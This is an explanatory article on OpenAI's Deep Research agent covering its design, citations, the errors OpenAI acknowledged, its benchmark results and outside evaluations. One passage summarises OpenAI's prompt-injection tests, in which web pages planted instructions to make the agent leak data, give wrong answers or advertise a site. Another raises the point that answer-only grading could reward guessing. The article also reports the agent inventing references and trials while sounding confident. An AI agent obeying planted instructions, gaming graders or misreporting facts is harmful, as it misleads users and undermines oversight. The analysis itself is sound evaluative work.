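# Isa Fulford on errors, citations and user trust in OpenAI's Deep Research

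## How Deep Research was built to be checked, 2023 to February 2025

Deep Research is an AI agent that OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. Given a question, it searches the web and reads for 5 to 30 minutes, then returns a long report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) described the reports as being at the level of a research analyst and promised that they would be easy to verify. At first, only Pro subscribers could use it, with a limit of 100 requests a month.

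Isa Fulford and Zhiqing (Edward) Sun led the research. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a podcast interview from late February 2025, Fulford said the project had started about a year earlier. OpenAI was then having success with reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and was training them mostly on mathematics and science. She and a colleague, Yash Patil, wanted to try the same training on online research, and they built a first demo with the engineer Thomas Dimson. According to Sequoia Capital's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, a summary of a later talk that an AI model drafted for the firm, the three built the demo by prompting existing models, without any new training. Josh Tobin, who was also on the podcast, joined later and led the product with Fulford.

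A Deep Research report saves hours only if the reader does not repeat the research, but without repeating any of it, the reader cannot know whether the report is right. OpenAI addressed this by letting readers trace individual claims to their sources.

### Quotations first

Fulford had taught developers a small version of this idea two years earlier. She and Andrew Ng, founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, presented *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, a short course released in April 2023. *Agents Go Deep*, an article in the school's newsletter, credits her as co-instructor of a second course, on building systems with ChatGPT's programming interface.

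*ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for developers*, a transcript posted by the learner pelayoarbues, includes a lesson in which Fulford asks the model about the AeroGlide UltraSlim Smart Toothbrush, a made-up product from a real manufacturer. The model describes it in convincing detail. She calls this a hallucination, a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or has no basis in the model's sources. She says this happens because a model has not memorised its training material perfectly and is poor at identifying the limits of its knowledge. When the answer should come from a given text, she recommends asking the model to find relevant quotations first and then answer from those. She adds that being able to trace the answer back to the source document often helps.

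It matters whether the model is given a text. In *Guideline lesson. Trying to reduce hallucinations*, a thread on the course forum, a learner told the model to find relevant information about the toothbrush before describing it, but didn't supply a document. The model listed a pressure sensor and a travel case as if it had found them. Other learners got better results by telling the model it could answer that it had found nothing, though one such prompt then failed on a real toothbrush. One participant concluded that a language model cannot verify that a product is real unless it can search the internet.

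Other researchers had connected quotation with trust before Fulford. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained models at DeepMind to cite specific evidence for their answers, because users would otherwise have to fact-check every claim themselves. Francis Song and Mia Glaese, who co-wrote that paper, later appear in the credits for Deep Research. The prompting tactic has also lasted. In *Reduce hallucinations*, Anthropic advises developers with long documents to have its model extract word-for-word quotations before it starts the task.

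Deep Research changed the 2023 approach in two ways. The agent finds the documents itself, which removes the toothbrush problem, at least in principle. The model also learns to work from sources in training, whereas in 2023 a developer had to write that into the prompt. Sun contrasted training with prompting in a March talk with Fulford that OpenAI (2025) hosted for its user forum, saying that with prompting you give the model instructions and hope that it follows them.

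### One request, from question to report

One example in OpenAI's launch post is a request from a researcher who wants to measure how glassy polymers, a class of stiff plastics, take up mixtures of gases. The researcher asks how mixtures differ from pure gases, how to predict their uptake with a standard equation called the dual-mode sorption model, and where those predictions go wrong. The researcher restricts the answer to "open-source information as of October 1, 2024."

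In ChatGPT, a separate model normally asks clarifying questions next, before the research model starts. Fulford told the OpenAI forum that the questions came from GPT-4o, then the company's general chat model. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a later guide for developers, describes a further step, in which an intermediate model rewrites the request and the user's answers into a longer prompt. The research model then starts on whatever it receives and asks no questions itself. OpenAI shows no clarifying questions for the polymer request, but an obvious one would have been whether "open-source information" meant papers that anyone may read free of charge or anything on the public web.

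Tobin told Sequoia Capital that the model then thinks about the request, searches, reads what it finds, works out how that bears on the request, decides what to look for next and repeats the cycle. It uses a simple browser to search, click and scroll, and a Python environment for calculations.

The polymer run went less smoothly than that description suggests. An early search found a paper published by MDPI, which the agent judged "probably open access". This was a safe guess, since MDPI's journals are open access, but it was still a guess about a condition the user had set. While reading the paper, the agent found two equations that might have been images, and it considered looking for them in the PDF or in earlier publications. One search phrase led it off topic, to equations for superconducting cables. Later it looked for another copy of a PDF in a university repository, doubted that the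 copy would display, and used a snippet from the search results instead. It narrowed its searches, outlined the report and picked four of its numbered results as the main citations.

Fulford argued for training the whole process, instead of writing it out as a program, because of detours like these. She told Sequoia that a researcher cannot predict them, so the model has to learn to change its strategy when it sees something unexpected.

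The finished report opens with the differences between pure gases and mixtures and then gives the equation for a single gas:

$$C(p) = k_D\,p + \frac{C'_H\,b\,p}{1 + b\,p}$$

Here $C$ is the amount of gas in the polymer at pressure $p$. The first term is the gas that dissolves in the material, which is proportional to the pressure. The second is the gas that settles in microscopic holes, where $C'_H$ is the holes' capacity and $b$ measures how strongly the gas binds to them. In a mixture, the gases compete for the holes, so each gas adds its own $b\,p$ to the denominator and every gas's uptake drops. The report ends with the model's weaknesses and a line of sources. A chemist could check the equation from memory, but anyone else needs the links, and might especially want to use them here because the agent had trouble with equations along the way.

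### What the training could reward

OpenAI trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document from 25 February, the tasks ranged from questions with a known answer to open-ended ones with a rubric, a set of criteria for a good response. A reasoning model graded each response against the known answer or the rubric.

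Sun showed the forum a training question with a known answer. The task was to find the title of a paper published between 2018 and 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The first two authors worked at Google Research, the third at New York University and the last at both Google Research and Brown University. To find the paper, the agent may have to collect years of conference papers, extract the authors and look up where each worked at the time.

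A grader handles this well because the title is either right or wrong, however fluent the writing. Over many such tasks, the training should favour persistence and double-checking, because those lead to right titles. But if the grader scored only the title, an agent that guessed correctly after confirming two of the four authors would score as well as one that confirmed all four. OpenAI does not say that the grader also checked how the agent found the title.

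Long reports are harder to grade. A rubric covers only the points its writer thought of, so a grader following it will probably miss a false sentence about something else and cannot penalise a report for omitting a fact the writer did not know. The grader also has to look at each cited page to check whether it supports the sentence next to the link. Fulford told Sequoia that the team tried to make citations correct during training, but OpenAI does not describe how in its account of the training.

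Known answers go out of date. When OpenAI tested the agent on questions about people, some apparent hallucinations turned out to be correct. The agent might list more children of a well-known person than the answer key did, because the key was old. Human review had limits too. Fulford told the forum that when the team read through runs on medical questions, they did not necessarily know whether the output was accurate.

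Tobin argued for this style of training by telling Sequoia that "you get what you optimize for", which he called probably the number one lesson of machine learning. That is a good argument for training on real research tasks, but also a reason to be cautious about the reports, because OpenAI optimised for a grader's score, which measures accuracy only as far as the grader can judge it.

### Citations, questions and the sidebar

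One of the podcast's hosts, Lauren Reeder, asked how the team makes sure the output is right. Fulford answered that the team wants users to be able to trust it, and that citations are part of this because users can see where the model gets its information. She immediately added that the model can still make mistakes.

According to the launch post, the agent can cite specific sentences or passages, so the reader doesn't have to search a whole page. In the example in OpenAI's guide to the developer version, a citation includes only the web address, the page's title, and the start and end of the part of the report it covers. It doesn't quote the source, so the reader has to find the supporting sentence.

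OpenAI went further than Fulford and wrote of a "well-documented, verified answer". The word "documented" is fair, but someone still has to check a claim against its linked source before it is verified.

Fulford gave different reasons for the clarifying questions. She told Sequoia Capital that the model responds best to a detailed request, but people do not naturally put every detail into a first prompt. In ordinary chat, they can add the missing details in a follow-up message and lose only a few seconds. Deep Research takes 5 to 30 minutes to respond, so the team had it ask its questions before starting the research. A month later, she told the forum that some users loved this and others found it annoying. Some had started to draft their requests with another model before sending them.

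The third device is a sidebar that summarises the agent's steps and lists its sources while it works. In its launch post, OpenAI says the summary and citations make a report easy to verify. Fulford mentioned the summary on the podcast to point out how inventive the searches can be, not to make that claim. A separate model, o3-mini, writes the summary by condensing the research model's reasoning, so the summary can omit doubts or hide unsupported steps in the reasoning.

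### Which errors a reader can catch

Hallucination is only one way for a report to go wrong. A misattribution cites a real source that does not support the claim. The polymer report mentions "one study" in which different fits to pure-gas data gave only rough agreement with measured mixtures; if the linked study found something else, that would be a misattribution. A weak source supports the claim but does not deserve the reader's confidence. The agent looked up the meaning of the model's constants in what the step summary calls a "lab report", and a careful reader would want to know whose it was. An omission is a relevant fact missing from a report that looks complete. A report can also answer a question that the user did not ask.

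| Error | Citations | Clarifying questions | Step summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Expose it when the reader finds no link, or no support behind the link | No help | May show that no search touched the point |
| Misattribution | Expose it, but only to a reader who reads the passage | No help | Little help, since the agent did visit the page |
| Weak source | Reveal where the claim comes from and leave the judgment to the reader | Help if the user names acceptable sources | Shows sites that the agent visited, cited or not |
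| Omission | No help | Help if they bring out a topic that the user forgot to mention | Offers hints, such as pages that failed to open |
| Misread request | Little help, since every link can be sound | Best chance, before the wait begins | May show the agent drifting off the subject |

Unlike the other two devices, the clarifying questions establish what the user wants before the research model opens any pages. They do nothing to ensure that the answer is true, so even a perfectly specified request can produce an invented figure. They can affect source quality if the user takes the chance to rule some sources out, and since February 2026 OpenAI has also let users restrict searches to sites they trust.

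If a source is wrong and the agent reports it faithfully, the citation will support a false claim. Citations also do little to help readers check conclusions that the agent draws from several pages. The polymer report calls the dual-mode model "a valuable first approximation", and a reader could confirm every cited fact in the report without learning whether a specialist would agree with that judgment.

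Omission is the hardest of these errors to catch. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote on the day the system card came out that checking the references will catch most hallucinations, but that readers have nothing to check when the agent's searches miss a crucial detail. The step summary helps a little if the reader knows the field well enough to notice which search is missing. In the polymer run, the user's rule about open sources probably excluded some relevant papers, and the finished report doesn't list them.

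## The errors Fulford and OpenAI acknowledged from February 2025 onward

On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Reeder asked, "How do you make sure that it's right?" Fulford pointed to the citations, then said the model could still make mistakes, hallucinate, or "trust a source that maybe isn't the most trustworthy source of information." She called this an active area for improvement and gave no date.

Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a longer list of limitations in its launch post. Deep Research could hallucinate facts or draw incorrect inferences, though it did so notably less often than existing ChatGPT models in the company's internal evaluations. It might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours, and its confidence was a poor guide to how often it was right. Reports and citations might contain minor formatting errors, and tasks might be slow to start. OpenAI expected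 all of this to improve quickly.

Fulford and OpenAI both listed hallucination and poor source judgment. Only OpenAI's list includes incorrect inferences, poor calibration and a prediction of quick improvement. As a research lead, Fulford presumably knew what the launch post listed, but the wording is OpenAI's.

Neither list mentions omission or misattribution. Tobin came closest to admitting omission when he told Sequoia that people get "90 percent of what they would have come up with on their own." He meant this as praise for the hours saved, and he didn't say how a user would identify the other 10%.

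Fulford also described an error that a user did catch. The father of her brother's friend had asked ChatGPT about an Austrian general and was sure that the answer was wrong. He found a record at a public library that proved it. Deep Research later got the answer right. The story makes Deep Research look good, but the man could judge both answers only because he knew the subject and had a record to compare them with.

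### Rumours and planted instructions

Reeder used Deep Research for the kind of task OpenAI warned about. Before buying a car, Reeder asked it to separate gossip about the next model from facts about the manufacturer's earlier releases. The report, which Reeder called amazing, suggested waiting a couple of months. This was only three weeks after Deep Research launched, too early to know whether the advice was good.

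In its February system card, OpenAI examined prompt injection, an attack in which a web page contains malicious instructions for the agent. The attack could make the agent leak private information or give a wrong answer, such as recommending the wrong product. OpenAI tested five versions, one of which tried to get a website advertised in the final answer. The text attacks succeeded in about 30 of 986 trials before extra safety training and in one of 985 afterwards. In a smaller set of multimodal tests, successes fell from about 18 of 161 to one of 181.

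OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its test cases and said that some risk remained. The test also covers only part of what Fulford described, because it measures whether the agent obeys commands it finds on a page. A sponsored review or an old price list contains no commands, so the agent has to recognise for itself that the page is a poor source, and the card has no score for that.

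### Wrong answers about people

The launch post gave no figures for hallucination. The system card, published three weeks later, included results from PersonQA, a set of questions about people that covers 18 categories of facts. OpenAI reported how often each model was right and how often it hallucinated, and later defined hallucinating as answering incorrectly. If the models declined to answer the remaining questions, readers can calculate how often each model was wrong when it did answer.

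| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| o1 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 15% | 63% | 41% |
| Deep Research | 86% | 13% | 1% | 13% |

On OpenAI's measure, Deep Research had a hallucination rate of 13%, only slightly better than o3-mini's 15%. But o3-mini's rate was low because it declined most of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about three times as often as Deep Research.

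Deep Research almost never declined to answer, which is reasonable for an agent that can look things up. Search probably explains much of its lead. OpenAI does not say whether the older models could search during this test. If they could not, the table mostly compares looking up facts with remembering them.

The 13% is also somewhat too high, because OpenAI's answer key was partly out of date. The company did not publish a corrected rate. An outdated key would count more correct answers as wrong for a model that searches than for one that relies on old training data, so the real gap between Deep Research and the older models may be larger than the table shows.

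The remaining errors matter more to a user than the ranking. OpenAI tried to reduce hallucinations by training the agent, partly to rely more on search, and by providing links to sources "for verification", so it was counting on readers to catch some of the errors. Outside testers whom OpenAI recruited to probe the agent also found that, in its reasoning, it sometimes hallucinated that it had access to particular tools. Since the sidebar summarises that reasoning, a user might read there about a step that the agent could not have taken.

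PersonQA tests single facts, but people use Deep Research for long reports. OpenAI also tested the agent on expert-level tasks that were closer to real use, which Fulford described to the OpenAI forum in March. Specialists in fields such as finance, law and engineering judged whether its answers were satisfactory. In its launch post, OpenAI said these experts found that the agent had automated hours of difficult work. The post's charts group the tasks by economic value and by the hours a person would need. Their scales stop at 25%, so the experts found at most about a quarter of the answers in any group satisfactory. An unsatisfactory answer could be incomplete without containing anything false.

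The pass rate correlated more closely with a task's estimated economic value than with the number of hours it would take a person. OpenAI concluded that different tasks are difficult for models and for people. This makes it harder for users to guess which reports need the most checking, because the agent may get a task wrong even if it looks quick to them.

### Confidence that does not match accuracy

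OpenAI acknowledged problems with the agent's calibration, so readers could not rely on it to flag uncertain claims. Reliable flags would have let them check only those claims.

Suppose that an agent makes 100 claims and attaches a confidence to each. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 95%, and 40 of those (80%) are true. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 80%, and 25 of those (50%) are true. A common way to measure calibration error is to take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, then average the gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

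$$\tfrac{50}{100}\,|95-80| + \tfrac{50}{100}\,|80-50| = 22.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The agent is overconfident in both groups, but the claims it is more confident in are true more often. In this example, answers given at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for all answers together. If the same pattern held when a user ran one question several times, keeping the answer with the highest confidence would make a correct answer more likely, despite the agent's poor calibration.

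Claims in Deep Research's prose reports do not normally come with confidence percentages. If a report states everything as plain fact, it implies 100% confidence, and its calibration error is the share of its claims that are wrong. On PersonQA, that would be about 13 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, Deep Research got 26.6% right. If it answered every question in the same certain tone, the error would be 73 points, and readers could not tell from the tone which questions were easy and which were very hard.

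One request in the launch post shows how this can affect a report. It asks for smartphone and language-learning data on 20 countries, with advice on where to launch a translation app. OpenAI printed the answers from GPT-4o and Deep Research side by side. GPT-4o's answer began with a warning that limited data made the request challenging. Deep Research produced a table, and OpenAI praised its country-by-country detail. But careful measurements and rough estimates look the same in a table, so readers depend on the agent to label which is which.

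Running the agent repeatedly can reveal some of the uncertainty that isn't apparent in its prose. On GAIA, a test of real-world questions that need browsing and reasoning, Deep Research scored 67.4% on a single attempt. When OpenAI ran it 64 times per question and took the consensus answer, the score rose to 72.6%. The gain was largest on the hardest questions, where the score rose from 47.6% to 58.0%. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning sign, but checking for it can take many queries. At launch, 64 runs on one question would have used almost two thirds of a Pro subscriber's monthly limit.

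OpenAI also had some evidence about whether Deep Research would answer "unknown" when it lacked the information to answer a question. In the system card, OpenAI reported results on BBQ, a test of social bias that includes questions the text doesn't settle. For example, a question might ask which of two men is forgetful, when the passage says only that one is old and the other young. Deep Research got 63% of these ambiguous questions right, compared with 96% for o1 and 97% for GPT-4o. When the text did settle the question, Deep Research was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o.

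OpenAI said that the low score came from the model's reluctance to choose "unknown" and did not necessarily mean that it stereotyped more than GPT-4o. This fits the PersonQA results, where Deep Research left only about 1% of the questions unanswered. Training a model to reason doesn't inevitably cause this reluctance, since o1-preview also scored 63% but its successor, o1, scored 96%. However, BBQ is multiple choice, and choosing "unknown" from a list is easier than noticing, while writing a report, that the sources don't settle a point.

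### What Fulford said later

In April, Fulford was a guest on the technology podcast No Priors. The show notes for *Inside Deep Research with Isa Fulford* (2025) list a chapter of about two and a half minutes called "Failure modes of agents", starting at 11:23, but do not name the failures. According to the notes, OpenAI was making Deep Research free for all users in the United States that day. Deep Research's links were part of its protection against hallucination, and it was now open to people who had never paid for a research tool and might not be used to checking one.

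In May, Sequoia Capital released a video of Fulford's later talk. According to a machine-written summary of the talk, hallucination was a limitation and the team was working on reliability. This matches what she had said in February, although the summary's wording is not hers.

In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Deep Research with Operator, an earlier agent that could click and type on websites. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, a podcast interview with Sun and their colleague Casey Chu, Fulford named a fault in Deep Research that was not on either of the February lists. She said that many people made several requests in one conversation, and that "it doesn't always work so well." This fault also makes errors harder to fix, because a reader who doubts a claim will naturally ask about it in the same conversation.

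When asked about the new agent's limits, Fulford talked about its actions. Deep Research could only read, which limited the harm it could do. The new agent could complete a task and still do damage along the way, for instance by buying a hundred versions of a product to make sure the user was satisfied. A mistake in a report usually does no harm until someone believes it and acts on it, so there is time to check it.

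OpenAI trained the new agent to ask for permission before it took actions with real consequences. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked in 91% of the relevant test cases, which the company considers an underestimate, and in every test involving a financial transaction. Deep Research asked its questions before it began the research and had no comparable step for asking about a doubtful claim along the way.

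Fulford also described a demonstration in which a colleague asked the agent to estimate OpenAI's valuation and build a financial model, with a spreadsheet and slides. Chu thought it had worked for 28 minutes. "Hopefully the model is correct", Fulford said, because its projection for the company was quite ambitious. She was probably half joking, but a forecast like this is hard to check because links can support only the figures that go into it.

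This interview is Fulford's most recent easily found comment on the faults of Deep Research.

### The more thorough agent scores lower

The July system card also included new hallucination tests. OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with a version of o3 that could browse the web, which is fairer than comparing it with models that may have answered without browsing. The tests used PersonQA and SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers.

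| Test | Result | ChatGPT agent | o3 with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Right | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| SimpleQA | Wrong | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| PersonQA | Right | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| PersonQA | Wrong | 4.3% | 2.4% |

Both models did much better on PersonQA than Deep Research had in February, when it got 13% of the questions wrong. This looks like the quick improvement OpenAI had predicted, but some of it may come from changes to the test, because OpenAI had said in February that future versions would need a more careful check of the answers. The July table has no new score for Deep Research itself, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement is due to a more accurate answer key.

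The new agent was wrong more often than o3 on both tests. This is surprising because OpenAI had reported at launch that Deep Research did better on expert tasks the more it browsed. OpenAI says the agent was too thorough for SimpleQA. When staff checked its answers by hand, they found cases where its research had uncovered possible flaws in the grading that o3 did not uncover, such as facts that may be wrong on Wikipedia.

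This is plausible, given that OpenAI had already found outdated answers in PersonQA, but the company does not say how many such cases there were. On SimpleQA, the agent had about 130 more answers marked wrong than o3 did. Flawed grading would explain that whole gap only if OpenAI had wrongly marked down about 130 more of the agent's answers than of o3's. OpenAI offers no explanation for the gap on PersonQA, where the agent's error rate was almost twice that of o3.

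## What the first outside testers found in 2025

In February 2025, the technology analyst Benedict Evans published *The Deep Research problem*. He knows the smartphone market well, so he tested the agent by checking the 20-country table in OpenAI's launch post, without running the agent himself.

The request was for "adoption rates" of Apple's iOS and Google's Android. For Japan, Deep Research gave about 69% iOS and 31% Android. A note under the table in OpenAI's post credits the shares to "StatCounter/Statista data (2023–24)", without distinguishing between the two sources.

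Evans looked for the 69% figure in both Statcounter and Statista. Statcounter hadn't shown it for Japan in over a year. Statista republishes other firms' data, and its numbers for Japan, which came from the research firm Kantar, were almost the reverse of the agent's. He then found a third figure from a Japanese regulator.

| Figure for Japan | What it measures | iOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
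| Deep Research | "Market share" | 69% | 31% |
| Kantar, through Statista | Recent phone sales | 36% | 63% |
| Japanese regulator | Phones in use | 47% | 53% |

The sources disagree partly because they measure different things. Worldpanel's *Android vs. iOS*, the page for the Kantar data, describes the figures as shares of sales over three months. That may explain why Evans saw them swing by up to 20 points from month to month, which would be strange if they measured phones in use. Another Statista page lists Android at 51.7%, so citing "Statista" alone doesn't show which figure is meant.

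The regulator's figure matches one from the Japan Fair Trade Commission, which reported 53.4% Android and 46.6% iOS in February 2023, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Japan FTC Published Report on Mobile OS and App Distribution Sector Inquiry*. The commission's summary of that report, *モバイルOS等実態調査報告書（概要）* (2023), takes its share of phones in use from a 2022 white paper by a research institute of the phone company NTT Docomo. It also warns that Statcounter counts page views, which vary from phone to phone. Even the best of these figures was therefore second-hand and predated the period in the agent's table.

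Evans had found a weak source and a misattribution. Fulford and OpenAI had both acknowledged that the agent could rely on weak sources, but neither had mentioned misattribution. Evans's wording doesn't rule out that Statcounter showed 69% at some point in 2023, in which case the agent's number was out of date rather than invented. The request was also vague, since "adoption" could mean phones sold, phones in use or time spent on them. A clarifying question could have settled that, but OpenAI's example doesn't show the agent asking one.

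The error affected the advice. Deep Research ranked Japan first among markets for a new iPhone app, citing "Japan's iPhone dominance", and described its top choices as countries where iOS had at least 50% to 60% of the market. Japan, with a 47% iOS share, would not meet that threshold.

Evans expected people to reply that models keep improving, but said that going from 85% of the table right to 91% would not help him, since he would still have to check every number. If each of the 20 iOS figures has the same independent chance $p$ of being right, the whole column is right with probability $p^{20}$, which is only 4% when $p$ is 85% and 15% when it is 91%. This supports Evans's point, but when $p$ is 99% the probability rises to 82%, so a model could become much more useful well before it reached the perfection he thought necessary.

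He left open whether developers should design products on the assumption that the model will sometimes be wrong or wait for a model that people can rely on by itself. He wrote that nobody knew whether the errors would go away.

### Six questions with known answers

FutureSearch, a company that builds its own research agents, published a broader evaluation, *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025), on 19 February. It describes six requests to which the company already knew the answers.

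| Request | Deep Research's answer | FutureSearch's answer | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score by an agent on Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 17.5% | 34.5% | Outdated source |
| UK excess deaths per million people by the end of 2023 | 2,730 | 3,473 | Old data and a bad extrapolation |
| Original source of a forecast of cybercrime costs | Statista | Cybersecurity Ventures | Wrong source |
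| World market for alternative meat in 2023 | $7.2 billion | $6.4 billion | Weak source |
| Table of Check Point's security products and the attacks they address | 34 products | 45 products | Omission, and wrong entries |
| OpenAI's current projects | Confirmed projects mixed with speculation | Several announced projects were missing | Rumour and omission |

On Cybench, the agent missed the result for OpenAI's own o1 model. FutureSearch thought the agent had favored agreement between several sources over the newest figure. That approach works badly for records, because a new record first appears in one place while the old one is still on many sites.

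Better searching would not have fixed every case. The agent had already found the original Cybersecurity Ventures document when it credited the forecast to Statista. It also reported reading the Good Food Institute's study of alternative meat, but took its figure from a less credible source. For excess deaths, it looked for confirmation on Reddit instead of using the full dataset from Our World in Data, a statistics site.

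FutureSearch's general complaints were similar to the problems OpenAI had admitted. The agent often gave wrong answers confidently when it should have expressed doubt, and it often chose company blogs or pages written to rank well in search engines over authoritative sources. FutureSearch added that the agent struggled to read PDFs, images and some websites.

FutureSearch's follow-up, *How Deep Research Agents Fail*, gives an example of what Deep Research did after failing to read such a page. The task was to find the original source of a claim that the United States needed over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. The claim cited CyberSeek, whose interactive map the agent could not read. Deep Research mentioned the correct source, job postings collected by the firm Lightcast, but gave up and named the wrong one. Perplexity's research agent kept searching and found the right answer, though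 on the excess-deaths question it ran nearly the same search six times. Fulford wanted training to make Deep Research flexible, but the CyberSeek case suggests that the agent had not yet learned when to persist.

FutureSearch judged Deep Research better than some competitors but significantly worse than intelligent human researchers. The company published no human scores on the six requests, so the comparison with humans is its judgment, not a measurement. It also had a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in a rival product, although its answers are specific enough for others to check.

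The article, subtitled "Six Strange Failures", describes selected cases, which show what kinds of error occur but not how often. The same is true of the single figure that Evans traced.

Later in 2025, results from newer models partly settled his question about whether the errors would persist. In FutureSearch's *A guide for LLM assisted web research*, ChatGPT with o3 and ordinary web search outperformed every other tool tested but was still clearly worse than a skilled human. In *AI assisted search-based research works now*, Willison, commenting online as simonw (2025), thought that o3 and o4-mini had crossed a threshold in how well they used search.

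### A medical review with invented papers

In July 2025, four eye researchers reported in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that they had asked research agents to write a full review article on oculomics, the study of what the eye reveals about the health of the rest of the body (Ong, Merle and colleagues, "Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis"). They chose the topic because they knew the field well.

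They tried tools from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, as well as Manus, a general agent. They used GPT-4o to improve their prompt. When the first results covered the field's landmark papers unevenly, they added a list of papers that the review had to cite. OpenAI's tool wrote the most convincing reviews, so they gave those, unedited, to experts and non-experts to assess independently.

The non-experts struggled to tell the result from a review by a human author. The experts found it mostly factually sound, and one thought that a mid-tier journal would probably accept it as a first draft. But they also found references to papers that did not exist, some attributed to real researchers, and real references with slightly altered titles. The text described clinical trials that had never taken place. It also falsely said that no AI device for oculomics had regulatory approval. The agent may have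 made that last error because it found no approved device and concluded that there were none.

Invented papers are hallucinations, a fault OpenAI had admitted, and readers can catch them by looking up the titles. The reviews also had passages with no citations, especially towards the end of the longer reviews. These missing citations go beyond the "minor formatting errors" in OpenAI's list of limitations and contradict its promise in the launch post that every output would be "fully documented, with clear citations".

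Giving the agent a list of papers reduced the number of invented references, but the agent then cut its reference list short. A user needs to know the field to write the list of papers. In several places, the agent also paraphrased earlier reviews without going back to the original studies, so it could repeat a reviewer's mistake while giving a valid citation.

The test covered one subject and a few versions of one article, and the paper gives no overall error rate. It does show that experts easily spotted factual errors that seemed harmless to readers without expertise.

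### Reports that impressed their readers

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried Deep Research the day after its launch. In *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, he described asking it how publishers could benefit from the Fediverse, a group of social networks that can exchange posts. The agent asked him four clarifying questions, including how technical the answer should be, and returned 4,955 words in five minutes. Google's research agent had answered the same request with about 2,000 words, which he found shallower in every way.

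Newton's second request was for an explanation of Deep Research and a comparison with Google's product. The report said Google had launched its version soon after OpenAI, but Google had launched first, in December. Newton had made the test hard on purpose, since the news was less than a day old and much of the coverage was paywalled. Still, he wrote that such a basic mistake should make readers wonder what else was wrong. He was impressed overall, and found the agent more useful the more he already knew about a subject.

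Timothy B. Lee ran a larger and fairer comparison for Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research*. Nineteen of his readers each sent a difficult question from their own field and received one report from OpenAI and one from Google, without being told which was which. Sixteen preferred OpenAI's report. Seven rated it at or near the level of an experienced professional, and most thought a person would need at least 10 hours to match it.

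Lee did not select the questions because the agent had failed on them, so his test is a better guide to typical quality than FutureSearch's. But he reported overall impressions, and a reader can be impressed by a report without checking each claim. A retired architect, one of the happiest readers, had asked for a building-code checklist for a school. The agent could not get past the paywall of the code's publisher, so it used public documents from places such as Arkansas and Nevada to piece together a 15,000-word list. The architect thought this would have taken a person six to eight hours or more. Whether the list was complete would depend partly on what was behind the paywall.

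Adam Kucharski wrote in *The shallowness of Deep Research* that the tool's research proposals would probably score a bit higher than GPT-4's, but not high enough to be shortlisted.

### What the reports left out

Willison noted that readers cannot find an omission by checking the references, and warned that headings, citations and confident arguments made the agent look more capable than it was. To find the gaps, a reader has to compare the report with an outside source. FutureSearch could count the 11 missing Check Point products because it had a list of all 45.

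In *Deep Research and Knowledge Value*, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, described asking Deep Research for a report on a friend's industry, including its major players and supply chain. The report answered every question but left out a private company so important that Thompson called the whole thing "completely wrong". He wrote that anyone else who read it would have had "the illusion of knowledge".

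Thompson's prompt was by far his most detailed, so vagueness was not the problem. Clarifying questions would have helped only if he had named the company in reply, and then he would not have needed the agent to find it. More searching might have turned up the missing Check Point products, but probably not the company Thompson had in mind, which barely had a web page.

OpenAI and Fulford had not listed omission among Deep Research's faults. Tobin told Sequoia Capital that people get 90% of what they would have found themselves, but this was an impression from users, not a measurement. Deep Research did much worse on the Check Point table. It listed 34 products with five cells each, or 170 cells in total. A complete table would have had 225 cells, and Deep Research got 118 of those right, or 52%.

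Even if 90% is typical, a report's usefulness depends on how well the reader knows the field. Someone who knows it can spot the missing tenth and add it, which is why Evans thought the agent could turn a couple of days' work on a familiar subject into a couple of hours. Someone new to the field would have to repeat the research to find out what was missing. The figure also gives every fact equal weight, but Thompson's report failed because it left out one company.

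In Tobin's favour, people also miss things, and the agent can find some of what they miss. A friend of Thompson's had spent more than a year seeing doctors about a medical problem. In ten minutes, Deep Research suggested a possible cause that a specialist had raised only the week before. Thompson did not yet know whether the suggestion was right, but the friend could ask a specialist about it.

FutureSearch considered it risky to use the agent for an introduction to a new topic, because it might leave out something important. On the podcast, Tobin said his favourite use was "learning about anything I want to learn about."

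## How well citations hold up and what checking costs, mid-2025 to December 2026

Evans and FutureSearch traced a handful of claims by hand. From mid-2025, other groups automated this work so that they could check thousands of citations. A language model splits a report into separate claims and pairs each one with the page it cites. A program downloads the page, and a language model acting as judge decides whether the text supports the claim. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass:

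$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\text{claim-page pairs that the judge finds supported}}{\text{all claim-page pairs}}$$

This covers only one of the three things a reader needs to know about a citation: whether the link works, whether the page supports the claim, and whether the page is reliable. Two examples from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, show how the answers can differ. One report said the UK competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but linked to the regulator's own page, which gave the date as 3 November. Another correctly put Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion, but cited a page that had apparently never existed. Across the benchmark, 10–20% of claims had citations that did not verify them.

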